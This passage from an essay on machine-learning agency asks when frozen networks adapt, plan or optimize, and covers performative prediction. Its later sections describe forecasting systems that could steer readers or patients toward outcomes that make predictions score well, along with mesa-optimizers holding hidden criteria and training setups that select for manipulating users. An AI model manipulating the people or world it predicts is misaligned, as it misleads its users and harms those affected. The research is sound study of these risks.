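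Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where one draws its boundary. Suppose someone replaces a heater with a device that cools the room. The existing thermostat will still turn the device on when the room is cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. In reinforcement learning, they likewise hold that the training process is an agent and the frozen policy "in general" is not, because the policy will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects.

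### The linear fit under the test

The network y = wx from the previous section gives the same result. Training it on the points (1, 2) and (2, 3) with squared error gave w = 1.6. If the developer switches to the total absolute error, |w − 2| + |2w − 3|, the error is 0.6 at w = 1.6 and reaches its minimum of 0.5 at w = 1.5. Retraining therefore gives w = 1.5 and lowers the output for the input 3 from 4.8 to 4.5, but a network already frozen at w = 1.6 still returns 4.8.

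Training also passes the check on consequences. If the loss did not depend on the network's outputs, its slope would be zero everywhere, and gradient descent would leave w at its starting value whatever else the developer changed. Training and the network together adapt to changes in the loss because the outputs affect it, but the network alone does not adapt.

This comparison may seem unfair, since only the training run receives the new loss. Kenton and colleagues require the mouse to be aware of a change, and they suggest achieving this by repeating the game many times. A mouse that learns only from earlier games could not react to a change within a single game either. But the frozen network has no way to receive the new loss, because its only input is the number x, and its calculation could not use that information anyway.

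Not all fixed functions have that problem. The previous section's one-step formula for the output at 3, which was 3(y₁ + 2y₂)/5, is as fixed as y = 1.6x, but it takes the training answers as input. It returns 4.8 for the answers 2 and 3, and 7.2 for the answers 2 and 5, without retraining. Its output would still not change after a switch to absolute error, because squared error is built into the formula.

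### A map from environments to policies

Another definition of an agent includes this kind of adaptation. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a map that returns a policy for every possible change to the environment. They call the agent *robustly capable* if the policy it returns is always optimal.

In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather based on reports from a weather station. It learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always reads zero. If someone checks its answers against another station, a robustly capable agent will stop repeating the reading and instead estimate the wind from the other measurements or from how windy it usually is.

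This definition is more permissive than Kenton and colleagues' because a map can return the same policy for every environment. The inspector's card is such a map, so it would count as an agent, though it would not meet the more demanding condition of robust capability. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems, so calling the card an agent makes little difference here.

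A fixed function could meet that condition. A function that takes a description of the change and an observation is mathematically the same as a map from changes to policies, because holding the description constant leaves a function from observations to acts. Richens and Everitt (2024) treat adaptation this way in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, where policies take a known change as an extra input and adapt to it without retraining. Similarly, a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment has to adjust without first trying out random decisions on them.

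Richens and Everitt prove that if such a policy does nearly as well as possible across a large enough set of changes, it must contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment.

The lamp example illustrates the method. Suppose a machine takes as input the number of defective lamps and the share of batches that are currently bad, and always picks the act with the lower expected loss, using the original losses of 2 and 1. After two defectives, it markets the batch if the share of bad batches is below 26.1% and withholds it if the share is higher. Anyone who knows the losses can calculate from this switching point that two defectives are about 1.42 times as probable in a bad batch as in a good one. In their proof, Richens and Everitt similarly look for the mixtures of changes at which the best act switches.

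The theorem covers almost all problems in which the act does not influence the environment, as in classification, but not changes in the objective. The proof uses only the policy's outputs, so it would apply equally to an enormous table with a separate card for every share of bad batches. We can therefore infer from the theorem what information a robust policy contains, but not whether the policy weighs any options when someone uses it.

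### Networks that learn after training has stopped

Frozen networks can adapt to what they observe. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues gave an early demonstration with recurrent networks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). These networks carry an internal state from one step to the next, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs even though the weights stay the same.

The networks were trained on 14 tasks. Ten involved prediction, such as watching tosses of a biased coin and giving the probability that the next one will be heads. The other four were *bandit* tasks, in which the network repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps, with a new coin or a new pair of machines drawn at random at the start. Training adjusted the weights so that the network did well on average across episodes.

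The best possible behavior in these tasks is known. For the coin, suppose every bias is equally likely in advance. After h heads in n tosses, a Bayesian gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. This is 1/2 before the first toss, 2/3 after one head, and 3/5 after heads, tails, heads. To match these predictions, a network with fixed weights must give different outputs as the tosses come in.

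Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task and found their behavior nearly indistinguishable from the Bayesian solution's over 500 episodes. An admissible rule can behave like a Bayesian however it works inside, so they also compared the internal states. In the coin task, a Bayesian only needs to track the numbers of heads and tails, which are the *sufficient statistics*. Mikulik and colleagues trained another network to translate the recurrent network's states into the Bayesian's. The translated states were close to the Bayesian's actual states and led to nearly the same outputs.

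Translation in the opposite direction was less accurate. The Bayesian is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but the recurrent network may be in two different states, and no translation can turn one state into two. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more about the past than they need, because training doesn't reward a minimal summary. In the bandit tasks, even the states of untrained networks translated well, probably because almost any history puts a large random network in a distinct state. Matching states are therefore weak evidence on their own, so it matters that the outputs matched too.

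In the bandit tasks, these networks pass a version of the causal test that the frozen line fails. If someone swaps the two slot machines before an episode, the network will still come to favor the better one without retraining. But if someone replaces the coins with ones that are all nearly fair, a network trained on coins of every bias will still predict heads with a probability of about 2/3 after a single head. Its weights encode the old prior, and only more training would change that.

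Frozen networks also do not have to weigh uncertainty as a Bayesian does. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) produced networks with different attitudes to risk by changing their training experience. If one box always pays nothing and another is equally likely to win or lose 1, a Bayesian who maximizes the expected payoff is indifferent between them, but a risk-averse agent takes the first. Networks became sensitive to risk when the training environment seemed to respond to their choices in advance, for example because another player made their plans more likely to succeed. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks to respond differently when probabilities were unknown.

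Later research has found similar adaptation in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer can learn a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which is called *in-context learning*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments in which Reuter and colleagues trained transformers to turn a whole dataset into a posterior distribution. The results were often close to those of standard Bayesian methods, even when the test data differed from the training data.

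*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers matched exact Bayesian posteriors to within a fraction of a bit on two artificial tasks. In one task, where a changing hidden state produced the sequences, the transformers were trained on sequences of length 20 and tested on lengths 30 and 50. The error grew smoothly with length, without the jump after step 20 that would probably have appeared if the network had simply memorized what to do at each of the first 20 steps. Evidence from inside the networks suggests that they work in stages, with early layers setting up the hypotheses and later ones eliminating some of them and refining the probabilities.

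A frozen transformer can carry out something like training. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that deep transformers spread inference over their layers. It cites earlier work on transformers that fit lines to the examples in their input, which showed that parts of a transformer can implement a form of gradient descent. The developer of y = wx uses gradient descent to find w and then freezes it, whereas such a transformer fits a new line whenever someone gives it new points. If gradient descent on weights counts as selecting, it is hard to see why the same calculation should not count inside a frozen network.

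### Networks that take the costs as an input

The networks described so far adapt to facts about coins, machines or data, but the standard for good performance stays the same. In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) trained networks that also adapt to a change in the loss function.

Straub and colleagues wanted to model how people aim when they throw a bean bag or slide a puck toward a target. A Bayesian model of a thrower combines a noisy impression of the distance with a prior and computes the aim with the lowest expected cost. This is slow for most cost functions, so they trained a small network to output the aim directly. They call this *amortizing* the problem, because most of the computation happens once, in training, and each later use takes little computation. The network takes as input the thrower's impression of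 the distance and the parameters of the decision problem, including those of the cost function.

One of their cost functions penalizes effort as well as inaccuracy:

cost = β(s − r)² + (1 − β)r²

Straub and colleagues show that the best aim for someone throwing a bag at a target is β times what it would be if only accuracy counted, where β is the weight on accuracy relative to effort. A thrower who would aim at 3 meters without regard to effort should aim at 2.7 meters when β is 0.9 and at 1.8 meters when β is 0.6. A frozen network that approximates this solution will output a shorter aim when someone lowers β.

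This resembles the enlarged lamp card with a column for each possible loss, except that the network computes its answers instead of looking them up. Straub and colleagues trained it on cost functions with values of β between 0.5 and 1, so it is not guaranteed to do well outside that range. A different form of cost function requires a new network, which takes about ten minutes to train.

Such a network changes its acts when the penalties change, but it does not fully pass Kenton and colleagues' test. Suppose a strong wind determines where every bag lands, regardless of aim. A thrower who understood this would have no reason to change their aim when effort was penalized more heavily. The network has no input for the wind, so it would still shorten its aim whenever someone lowered β. This response was useful in training because of its consequences, but it does not depend on whether those consequences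 still follow.

The network also has no step that proposes several aims and compares them. The numbers pass once through four hidden layers, and the network outputs an aim. Most of the work of finding good aims happened during training. Someone who thinks choosing requires comparing options could therefore say that this network adapts to new costs without choosing anything.

### Networks that search

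A trained network that compares options can meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. They call a network that meets it a *mesa-optimizer*, or learned optimizer. During training, it acquires a criterion for scoring options, and this criterion may differ from the training loss.

The lamp example shows how such a difference could go unnoticed. Suppose a network calculates the expected loss from marketing each batch and from withholding it, then picks the act with the lower expected loss. In training, 15% of batches are bad, and marketing a bad batch costs twice as much as withholding a good one. The network's internal figure for this ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 4 without changing any of its acts, so training would not push the figure towards 2 rather than 3.5.

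If the share of bad batches rises to 25% and both networks receive this information, the network with an internal figure of 2 will still market a batch with two defectives, while the one with 3.5 will withhold it, even though the two had the same training loss.

Testing a system under varied conditions can help reveal such differences, as Straub and colleagues found when they used their networks to infer people's priors and costs. Someone who throws short may dislike effort or expect targets to be close. In simulations, 45 throws at each of two levels of visual uncertainty separated these explanations better than 90 throws at a single level.

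The clearest evidence of search inside a frozen network comes from the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can get a box stuck, which may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network was *model-free*, meaning that its developers had not given it an explicit model of how the game works or a planning procedure.

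Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the results. They first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether it would later push a box off each square of the board, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network seems to represent its future moves.

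The decoded moves usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and Bush and colleagues could watch these paths develop. In one example, the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. It extended some paths forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once, which Bush and colleagues compare to an algorithm called bidirectional search. When they altered the internal plans, the network's behavior changed accordingly, which is better evidence of planning than a probe's success alone. The network also performed better when they gave it extra time to compute.

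Language models do some planning too, though the evidence so far is more mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could recover the whole board from the network's internal activity, and when they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. A model of the current position is useful for planning, but having one doesn't show that the network plans ahead.

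Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a stricter criterion. They say a language model plans a word if its internal representation of that word causes it to produce the word later and also shapes the words leading up to it. They argue that decoding a future word from a model's activity is not enough to show planning, because one could also decode later outputs from a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and counting this way requires no planning.

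In one test, Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an accountant", a model must produce "an" before "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the smallest models always produced "a". Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represented the planned word. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, even in some models that usually got it wrong.

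Longer plans were rarer. The larger Qwen-3 models could complete a rhyming couplet more than half the time, but they seldom planned the line to lead up to the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found such planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" before starting the second line, and this representation influenced the rest of the line. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports replicating the finding in open models. The Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's feature analysis are small by current standards, and planning increased with size. Even so, a model that prepares for one word has not necessarily compared several and picked the best.

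The reasoning that language models write out before they answer can be misleading evidence of search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the sequences of moves that models considered in writing. The models sometimes explored many moves ahead, but the best explanation of their final choices used only the shallow part of the search. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model that wrote out conditional plans for a game on a three-by-three board. In two examples, the model misdescribed the board and still chose the best move, so it probably did not base its choice on the written description.

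A system can also search without being able to adapt to a new objective. The Sokoban network searches, and it can form a new plan if someone moves a target on the board. But its only input is the board, so if its developers decided that boxes should stay off the targets, the frozen network would continue to push them on. The bean-bag network, by contrast, responds to new costs without any apparent search. A system could also do both, like a manufacturer who reads about a new law and recalculates the cut-off.

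All of these networks are fixed functions once training ends, so we cannot use that fact to determine which of them choose. We have to find out what information they take in, whether they compare possible acts, and which changes in the consequences would lead them to act differently.

### A language model told a new objective

Language models usually run with frozen weights, but users can describe almost anything in the input, including a new objective. Suppose a user explains the lamp problem to a model, with 15% of batches bad and two defectives in the sample. If marketing a bad batch costs twice as much as withholding a good one, the model should recommend marketing. If the user then mentions a new law that makes it cost ten times as much, the model should recommend withholding. A model that gets both answers right has adapted to the change without retraining.

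Kenton and colleagues say that humans pass their test reliably, partly because it is easy to tell them in ordinary language that their actions now have different consequences. Allowing this for people but not for language models would be inconsistent. Their claim that frozen policies are not agents "in general" fits policies that cannot be told of such changes, like those of the thermostat and the Sokoban network, but it doesn't follow that no frozen model could pass.

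One could object that the model hasn't adapted, because its policy is the whole function from prompts to responses, and this function stays the same when the user mentions the new law, which is just another observation. But one could also describe the manufacturer as having always been disposed to switch cut-offs on hearing of such a law. Perhaps they differ because the manufacturer will remember the law tomorrow, while a model without memory won't carry it into the next conversation. That affects how long the adaptation lasts, but both have adapted during the conversation.

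The check on consequences is harder to apply to a language model. The experimenter could tell the model that the batch has already left the warehouse, so its recommendation will make no difference. If the recommendation still depends on the cost of marketing a bad batch, that doesn't show that consequences are irrelevant to the model, because a person who likes puzzles would also go on giving the correct answer. A better test is to let the model issue a command that ships or withholds the batch, and to tell it in some trials that the command is disconnected. If its use of the command varies with the cost only when the command works, that is much better evidence that it acts because of the outcome.

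Even a model that passes this test may get its objective entirely from the prompt. If one user asks it to protect customers and another asks it to clear the warehouse, it may pursue each aim equally well. The model together with its instructions would then count as an agent in both conversations, but with a different goal in each. This would not show that the model has either goal without those instructions.

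A few correct answers would also be weak evidence that the adaptation is general, because the arithmetic in the lamp problem is simple and a model might have seen many similar exercises in training. Richens and Everitt prove that anyone with an accurate causal model of an environment can work out good policies for any objective that depends on the variables in it. A language model with such a causal model would have the information it needs to pursue an unfamiliar objective, but the theorem does not guarantee that it would use that information. To test whether it does, an experimenter could combine changes that are unlikely to appear together in any textbook, such as raising the cost of marketing a bad batch, saying that the inspector has been counting working lamps as defective and vice versa, and swapping the commands for shipping and withholding.

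## What changes when predictions affect what they predict

A language model that can ship a batch of lamps can obviously affect the world. A forecaster can affect it just by publishing a number that people act on. The forecaster can then get a lower loss either by describing the world more accurately, which is the only way in the problems Wald studied, or by making the world easier to describe.

### The fixed world in Wald's risk

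In Wald's formula for risk, the rule determines the act, but neither the state nor the probabilities of the observations depend on the rule. If the manufacturer adopts a stricter cut-off, a batch with 4% defective lamps still has 4%. The seabass classifier relies on the similar assumption that the fish do not change in response to it.

Suppose an event has probability q, and a forecaster who announces the probability t has a loss equal to the squared error. The expected loss is

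q(1 − t)² + (1 − q)t² = q(1 − q) + (t − q)²

The first term on the right measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how inaccurate the forecast is. If q is fixed, only the second term depends on t, so any method that lowers the expected loss, including blind trial and error, must bring the forecast closer to q.

Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The theory of such rules usually assumes a fixed world too. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds the assumption stated openly in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, under which "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". (The principal is whoever asks for the forecast.)

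In a fixed world, we can tell little about agency from the acts alone, as with the clerk and the card. A network that chooses its output to get a low loss will output q, and so will one that has only learned past frequencies.

### A forecast that causes shortages

Now suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast t of the probability that the shops will run out of lamps this week. More readers stock up when the forecast is higher, so the actual probability of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.5t. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions *performative* if they influence what they predict. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" is a performative utterance because it makes a promise instead of describing one.

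The newspaper starts by announcing a shortage probability of 0, and shortages occur in 20% of weeks. It retrains its model on those weeks and announces 0.2, which raises the frequency to 30%. Further retraining gives forecasts of 0.3 and then 0.35, and the forecasts approach 0.4, where the forecast equals the frequency.

| Forecast | Probability of a shortage | Uncertainty | Inaccuracy | Expected loss |
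|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

Each round of retraining makes the forecast more accurate but raises the expected loss. Substituting 0.2 + 0.5t for q in the formula gives an expected loss of 0.20 + 0.10t, which is lowest, at 0.20, when the announced forecast is 0. That forecast is 20 percentage points too low, but it keeps readers calm, which makes their behavior easier to predict.

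Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data produced when people use it. They call a model *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower expected loss when each is measured on the data it would itself produce. Here the stable forecast is 0.4 and the optimal one is 0. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss curves steeply enough and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. Stable and optimal models are close together if the model's influence on the data is weak, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

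The newspaper fits Wald's scheme if we redefine the state as the way readers respond, which is the whole formula 0.2 + 0.5t. The loss from announcing t is then 0.20 + 0.10t, so anyone who knows the formula and wants only a low loss should announce 0. We can therefore no longer infer from a low loss that the forecast is accurate.

The two networks, which were indistinguishable in a fixed world, now give different forecasts. The one that outputs its estimated probability of a shortage will settle at 0.4, while the one that outputs the forecast with the lowest expected loss will give 0. The choice between them also affects people who need lamps, but a forecast with a low loss isn't necessarily good for them. If the formula were 0.3 + 0.5t, the expected loss would be 0.30 − 0.10t. The optimal forecast would then be that a shortage is certain, and announcing it would make a shortage 80% probable.

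### Who could find the optimal forecast

Ordinary gradient descent moves away from the optimal forecast of 0 even if it starts there, because it calculates the slope from last month's outcomes and treats them as fixed. At a forecast of 0, the slope of the expected loss with q held at 0.2 is 2(0 − 0.2) = −0.4, so the algorithm raises the forecast. The slope that includes the readers' response is +0.1, which would push the forecast down.

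Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain why the optimal model is harder to find than a stable one. Checking that a model is stable requires only that model and the data it produces, but checking that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each on the data it would produce.

A training process can make such comparisons without any theory of why one model does better. Suppose a newspaper chain publishes one model's forecast of 0 in one town and another model's forecast of 0.4 in a second town for 100 weeks, then keeps the model with the lower average loss. There is a more than 80% chance that it will keep the model that forecasts 0. If the chain instead publishes only the 0.4 forecast and scores both models on the weeks that follow, shortages occur 40% of the time, so the forecast of 0 has an expected loss of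 0.40, against 0.24 for the accurate one. The models and the loss function are the same in both cases, but which model wins depends on whether each model's forecasts are published in a separate town.

A network could also find the optimal forecast by itself if it had a model of how readers respond and chose the forecast with the lowest expected loss. Having the model is not enough, because a network could instead use it to solve t = 0.2 + 0.5t and report 0.4 honestly.

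The causal test of agency depends on who would adapt if the response changed. If the formula became 0.3 + 0.5t, the chain's comparison of towns would start to favor a forecast of 1, and so would a network that learned of the change and recalculated. A frozen network that always outputs 0 would still output 0.

The developers are a third candidate for the agent, because they may deliberately look for the optimal model. Miller and colleagues develop methods for finding it, and Kehrenberg and colleagues say it is typically more desirable than the stable model because its risk is lower. Researchers who worry about manipulation consider the optimal model dangerous. The two sides disagree partly because they have different examples in mind. A bank whose loss includes everything it cares about has good reason to count its own influence on borrowers, but a newspaper that announces 0 has misled its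 readers.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting system whose developers want it to be accurate, but which ends up interfering with the world it predicts. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes the story's main worries. If the system predicts that stocks will rise, people buy them and the prices rise. Training for accuracy may favor a dull or oppressive world because such a world is easier to predict. Part of the network may even come to think strategically. It would survive training because its predictions are useful, but it would shape some of them to serve other purposes.

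John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that none of this should be expected by default. A learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. The system's world model might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, but nothing would identify that object as the system itself. To exploit its influence, the system would also need access to its prediction before it had finished computing it. Stochastic gradient descent only searches for weights that fit a set of examples, which John_Maxwell summarized using Demski's distinction as "Selection, not control."

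Hubinger objected in the comments that training favors simple networks. If the data forced a network to model its own behavior, the simplest solution would be to reuse the machinery that makes its predictions instead of storing a second copy, and the network would then in effect identify what it was modeling as itself. John_Maxwell answered that containing the machinery is different from recognizing it. They did not settle the disagreement, and neither had experimental evidence.

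Lukas Finnveden more usefully asked where the loss comes from. If the developers assemble all the examples beforehand, no prediction can change the outcome that determines its score, and Finnveden agreed that the system would probably not learn to influence outcomes. If the system predicts future events and the developers score it after those events happen, training can reward predictions that came true because the system made them. John_Maxwell thought this was closer to reinforcement learning than to the design in the post. Finnveden replied that developers who had not thought about predictions influencing outcomes might set up such training and believe they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

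This seems right, but it covers two outcomes. In the shortage example, gradient descent on fresh outcomes leads to 0.4, which is self-fulfilling but honest. Finnveden accepted that gradient descent holds the data constant in its calculations, and was more confident about an algorithm that makes random changes and keeps what works. That kind of algorithm could reach 0.

Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, showed that a system can drift toward predictability without anyone aiming for it. Suppose that when the system announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B otherwise, and when it announces B, B always happens. The system estimates how often B happens, assuming its announcements have no effect, and announces B with that probability. If it starts by announcing B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so the estimate rises until the system always announces B. Demski gave a looser example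 of someone who tends to do whatever the system predicts they will do. Their behavior becomes more regular, the predictions become more accurate, and the habits become established. He suggested that the person and the system together carry out an optimization that neither performs alone.

Detailed self-knowledge may not be needed either. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell's follow-up, considers a system with only a rough outside view of itself. A commenter on the first post had described how such a system could make its view true. If it believes that the box on the desk always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips, it can work out which answer that is and give it.

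### Testing which training setups select for steering

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran early experiments on the part of this dispute that concerns training. *Auto-induced distributional shift* occurs when an algorithm's own outputs change its data. The algorithm has an incentive to cause this shift if doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is *revealed* if a learner with plenty of capacity and training would learn to pursue it, and *hidden* otherwise.

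Their first test is a prediction problem with no inputs and two random targets, both with a mean of 0. The intended solution is to predict 0 for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one target adds at least 0.25 to its expected squared error now and removes the other target's variance on the next step, which makes that other target perfectly predictable.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the reward in the current round by half a point and raises it in the next by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so an agent trained as intended should defect. The policy is a single number that determines the probability of defecting.

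With plain training, the learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often failed, sacrificing present performance to make the future easier. Larger populations and more frequent replacement both made failure more common.

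A policy that consists of one number cannot contain a model of its influence, so the foresight was not in the policy. Some learners happened to cooperate, and the outer process kept them because they later received the benefits of their own cooperation. Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's cooperation went to the next learner. This *context swapping* reduced failures to nearly the level of plain training, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were 10 of them and replacement happened after every step.

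The same behavior can arise without an outer process. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no population and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that rarely changes its action mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its estimates therefore credit cooperation with the effect of the previous move. A developer who inspected only the reward and the discount rate would have had no reason to expect this.

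In a third experiment, a simulated news service predicted what users would click. Showing people a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw tended to leave. In 20 trials with populations of 20 learners, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, and context swapping did not prevent it.

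All three environments are artificial, and Krueger and colleagues built the opportunity for influence into each, so we cannot infer from the experiments how often real recommender systems steer their users. But the experiments are good evidence that developers can change whether training selects for steering without changing the loss function.

### Later results on steering and honest forecasts

Competition between companies may work like population-based training. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists it among the ways steering could arise without anyone calculating a gradient through a prediction's effects. Customers who choose between forecasting firms by their records are comparing whole deployments if each firm influences its own customers. The paper also lists networks that search for the prediction with the best expected score, and networks that learn from historical data but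 generalize badly once their predictions have effects.

Hudson's example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No accurate forecast exists, since announcing 90% leads to extra care and a risk of 20%, while announcing 20% leads to no extra care and a risk of 90%. Retraining moves the forecast back and forth across the threshold. Expected squared error is lowest, at 0.13, when the forecast is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the patient gets no extra care.

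The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one with care and one without. The predictor would then do best to report a 90% risk of death without care and a higher risk with it. The hospital would see no point in treating the patient. Because death without care was nearly certain, the predictor's expected loss would be 0.09, compared with 0.16 for an honest forecast on a patient who received care. Hudson's remedy is to use two predictors and score each by how much it beats the other. A more predictable outcome helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage from it, but a predictor does gain by exposing the other's exaggeration.

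Hudson tested this in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training gradient deliberately included each prediction's effect on the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about whichever action the decision maker took but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision maker was worse off. With competition, both kinds of accuracy improved. In models that had already learned to steer the decision, competition between two slightly different predictions also reduced steering faster and further than removing the incentive did.

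Changing the scoring rule for a single forecaster helps less. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper rule there are cases where the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate even though exactly one accurate forecast exists. For events with two outcomes, there are rules that make the error as small as one likes if the forecast's influence is bounded, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

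Sometimes there are several accurate forecasts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a newspaper that predicts a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct once published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so the score gives no reason to prefer the world in which the bank probably survives. A forecaster who cared only about the score would rather announce that a run is certain than make either forecast, because that announcement raises the probability of a run to 94.6% and has an expected squared error of only 0.054.

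*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) treats the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts as discretion that a capable system could use to favor outcomes it likes. It proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, selected by a fixed mathematical rule, instead of a single number. This removes the discretion, but a wide range of probabilities may not help a reader decide whether to withdraw their savings.

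*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) deals instead with the training process. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and use only that dataset to choose between saved versions. The predictor can still forecast the consequences of actions, but the current training run does not reward it for the effects of its forecasts. According to the paper, choosing versions by their errors after deployment would create pressure to steer the world. The design turns Finnveden's distinction into a rule for developers, who could not choose a version for its record with customers.

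A good record can also mislead when a model influences the people whose behavior it predicts. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study this influence on the people in the sample, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, an app's existing users fulfill its predictions while everyone else does the opposite, so the developers see a low loss and expect it to continue. Rodemann and colleagues find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

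### Deployed predictors as policy

Institutions usually adopt predictive systems to change something. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that deploying such a system amounts to a policy intervention, because it changes how judges, doctors or caseworkers make decisions. They want institutions to evaluate these systems by their effects on people as well as by their accuracy. More than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk assessments in deciding whom to release before trial. A risk score can affect whether someone waits for trial in jail, where they have little opportunity to miss a court date or commit the crime that the score was supposed to predict.

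Predictions can be accurate or beneficial without being both. A university in Georgia raised its graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a randomized trial of advising based on student data. A system in Wisconsin that predicted which pupils would drop out seems to have had little or no effect. In an earlier trial of a tool that recommended programs for job seekers, caseworkers mostly ignored the recommendations. When recommendations are ignored, they have almost no influence on outcomes, and Wald's assumption of a fixed world is a reasonable approximation.

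Liu and colleagues evaluate a system against what the institution would do without it, such as leaving the decision to a judge or ranking applicants by simple categories. The institution chooses between these policies, so the statistician in this problem is the court or the hospital. Its losses are needless detentions or deaths, whereas a developer who trains the model on squared error is solving a problem with a different loss.

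A forecast can even be valuable because it leads people to prevent what it predicts. In the summer of 2014, one widely reported projection put Ebola cases at 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody intervened further. The actual number was far lower, partly because the projection helped bring about an international response. Anyone who chose forecasting methods by how close their figures came to the final count would have rejected the method behind this projection.

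## Whether low loss is evidence that a network has goals

In the shortage example, a network that always forecasts 0 has the lowest possible expected loss, whether it worked out how readers respond or a newspaper chain merely kept it for its record. Yet people often infer from a network's low loss that it aims at something. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Training minimizes a loss.
2. The trained network is what minimizes that loss.
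3. Therefore, the trained network aims at low loss.

The two premises of the argument from low loss to goals use "minimizes" in different senses. Training minimizes the loss by selecting among settings of the weights. The network minimizes it only in the sense that its loss is low, just as the number 3 minimizes (x − 3)² without having a goal. To show that the network has goals, one would have to show that it produces its outputs because they lead to a low loss, and neither premise supports that.

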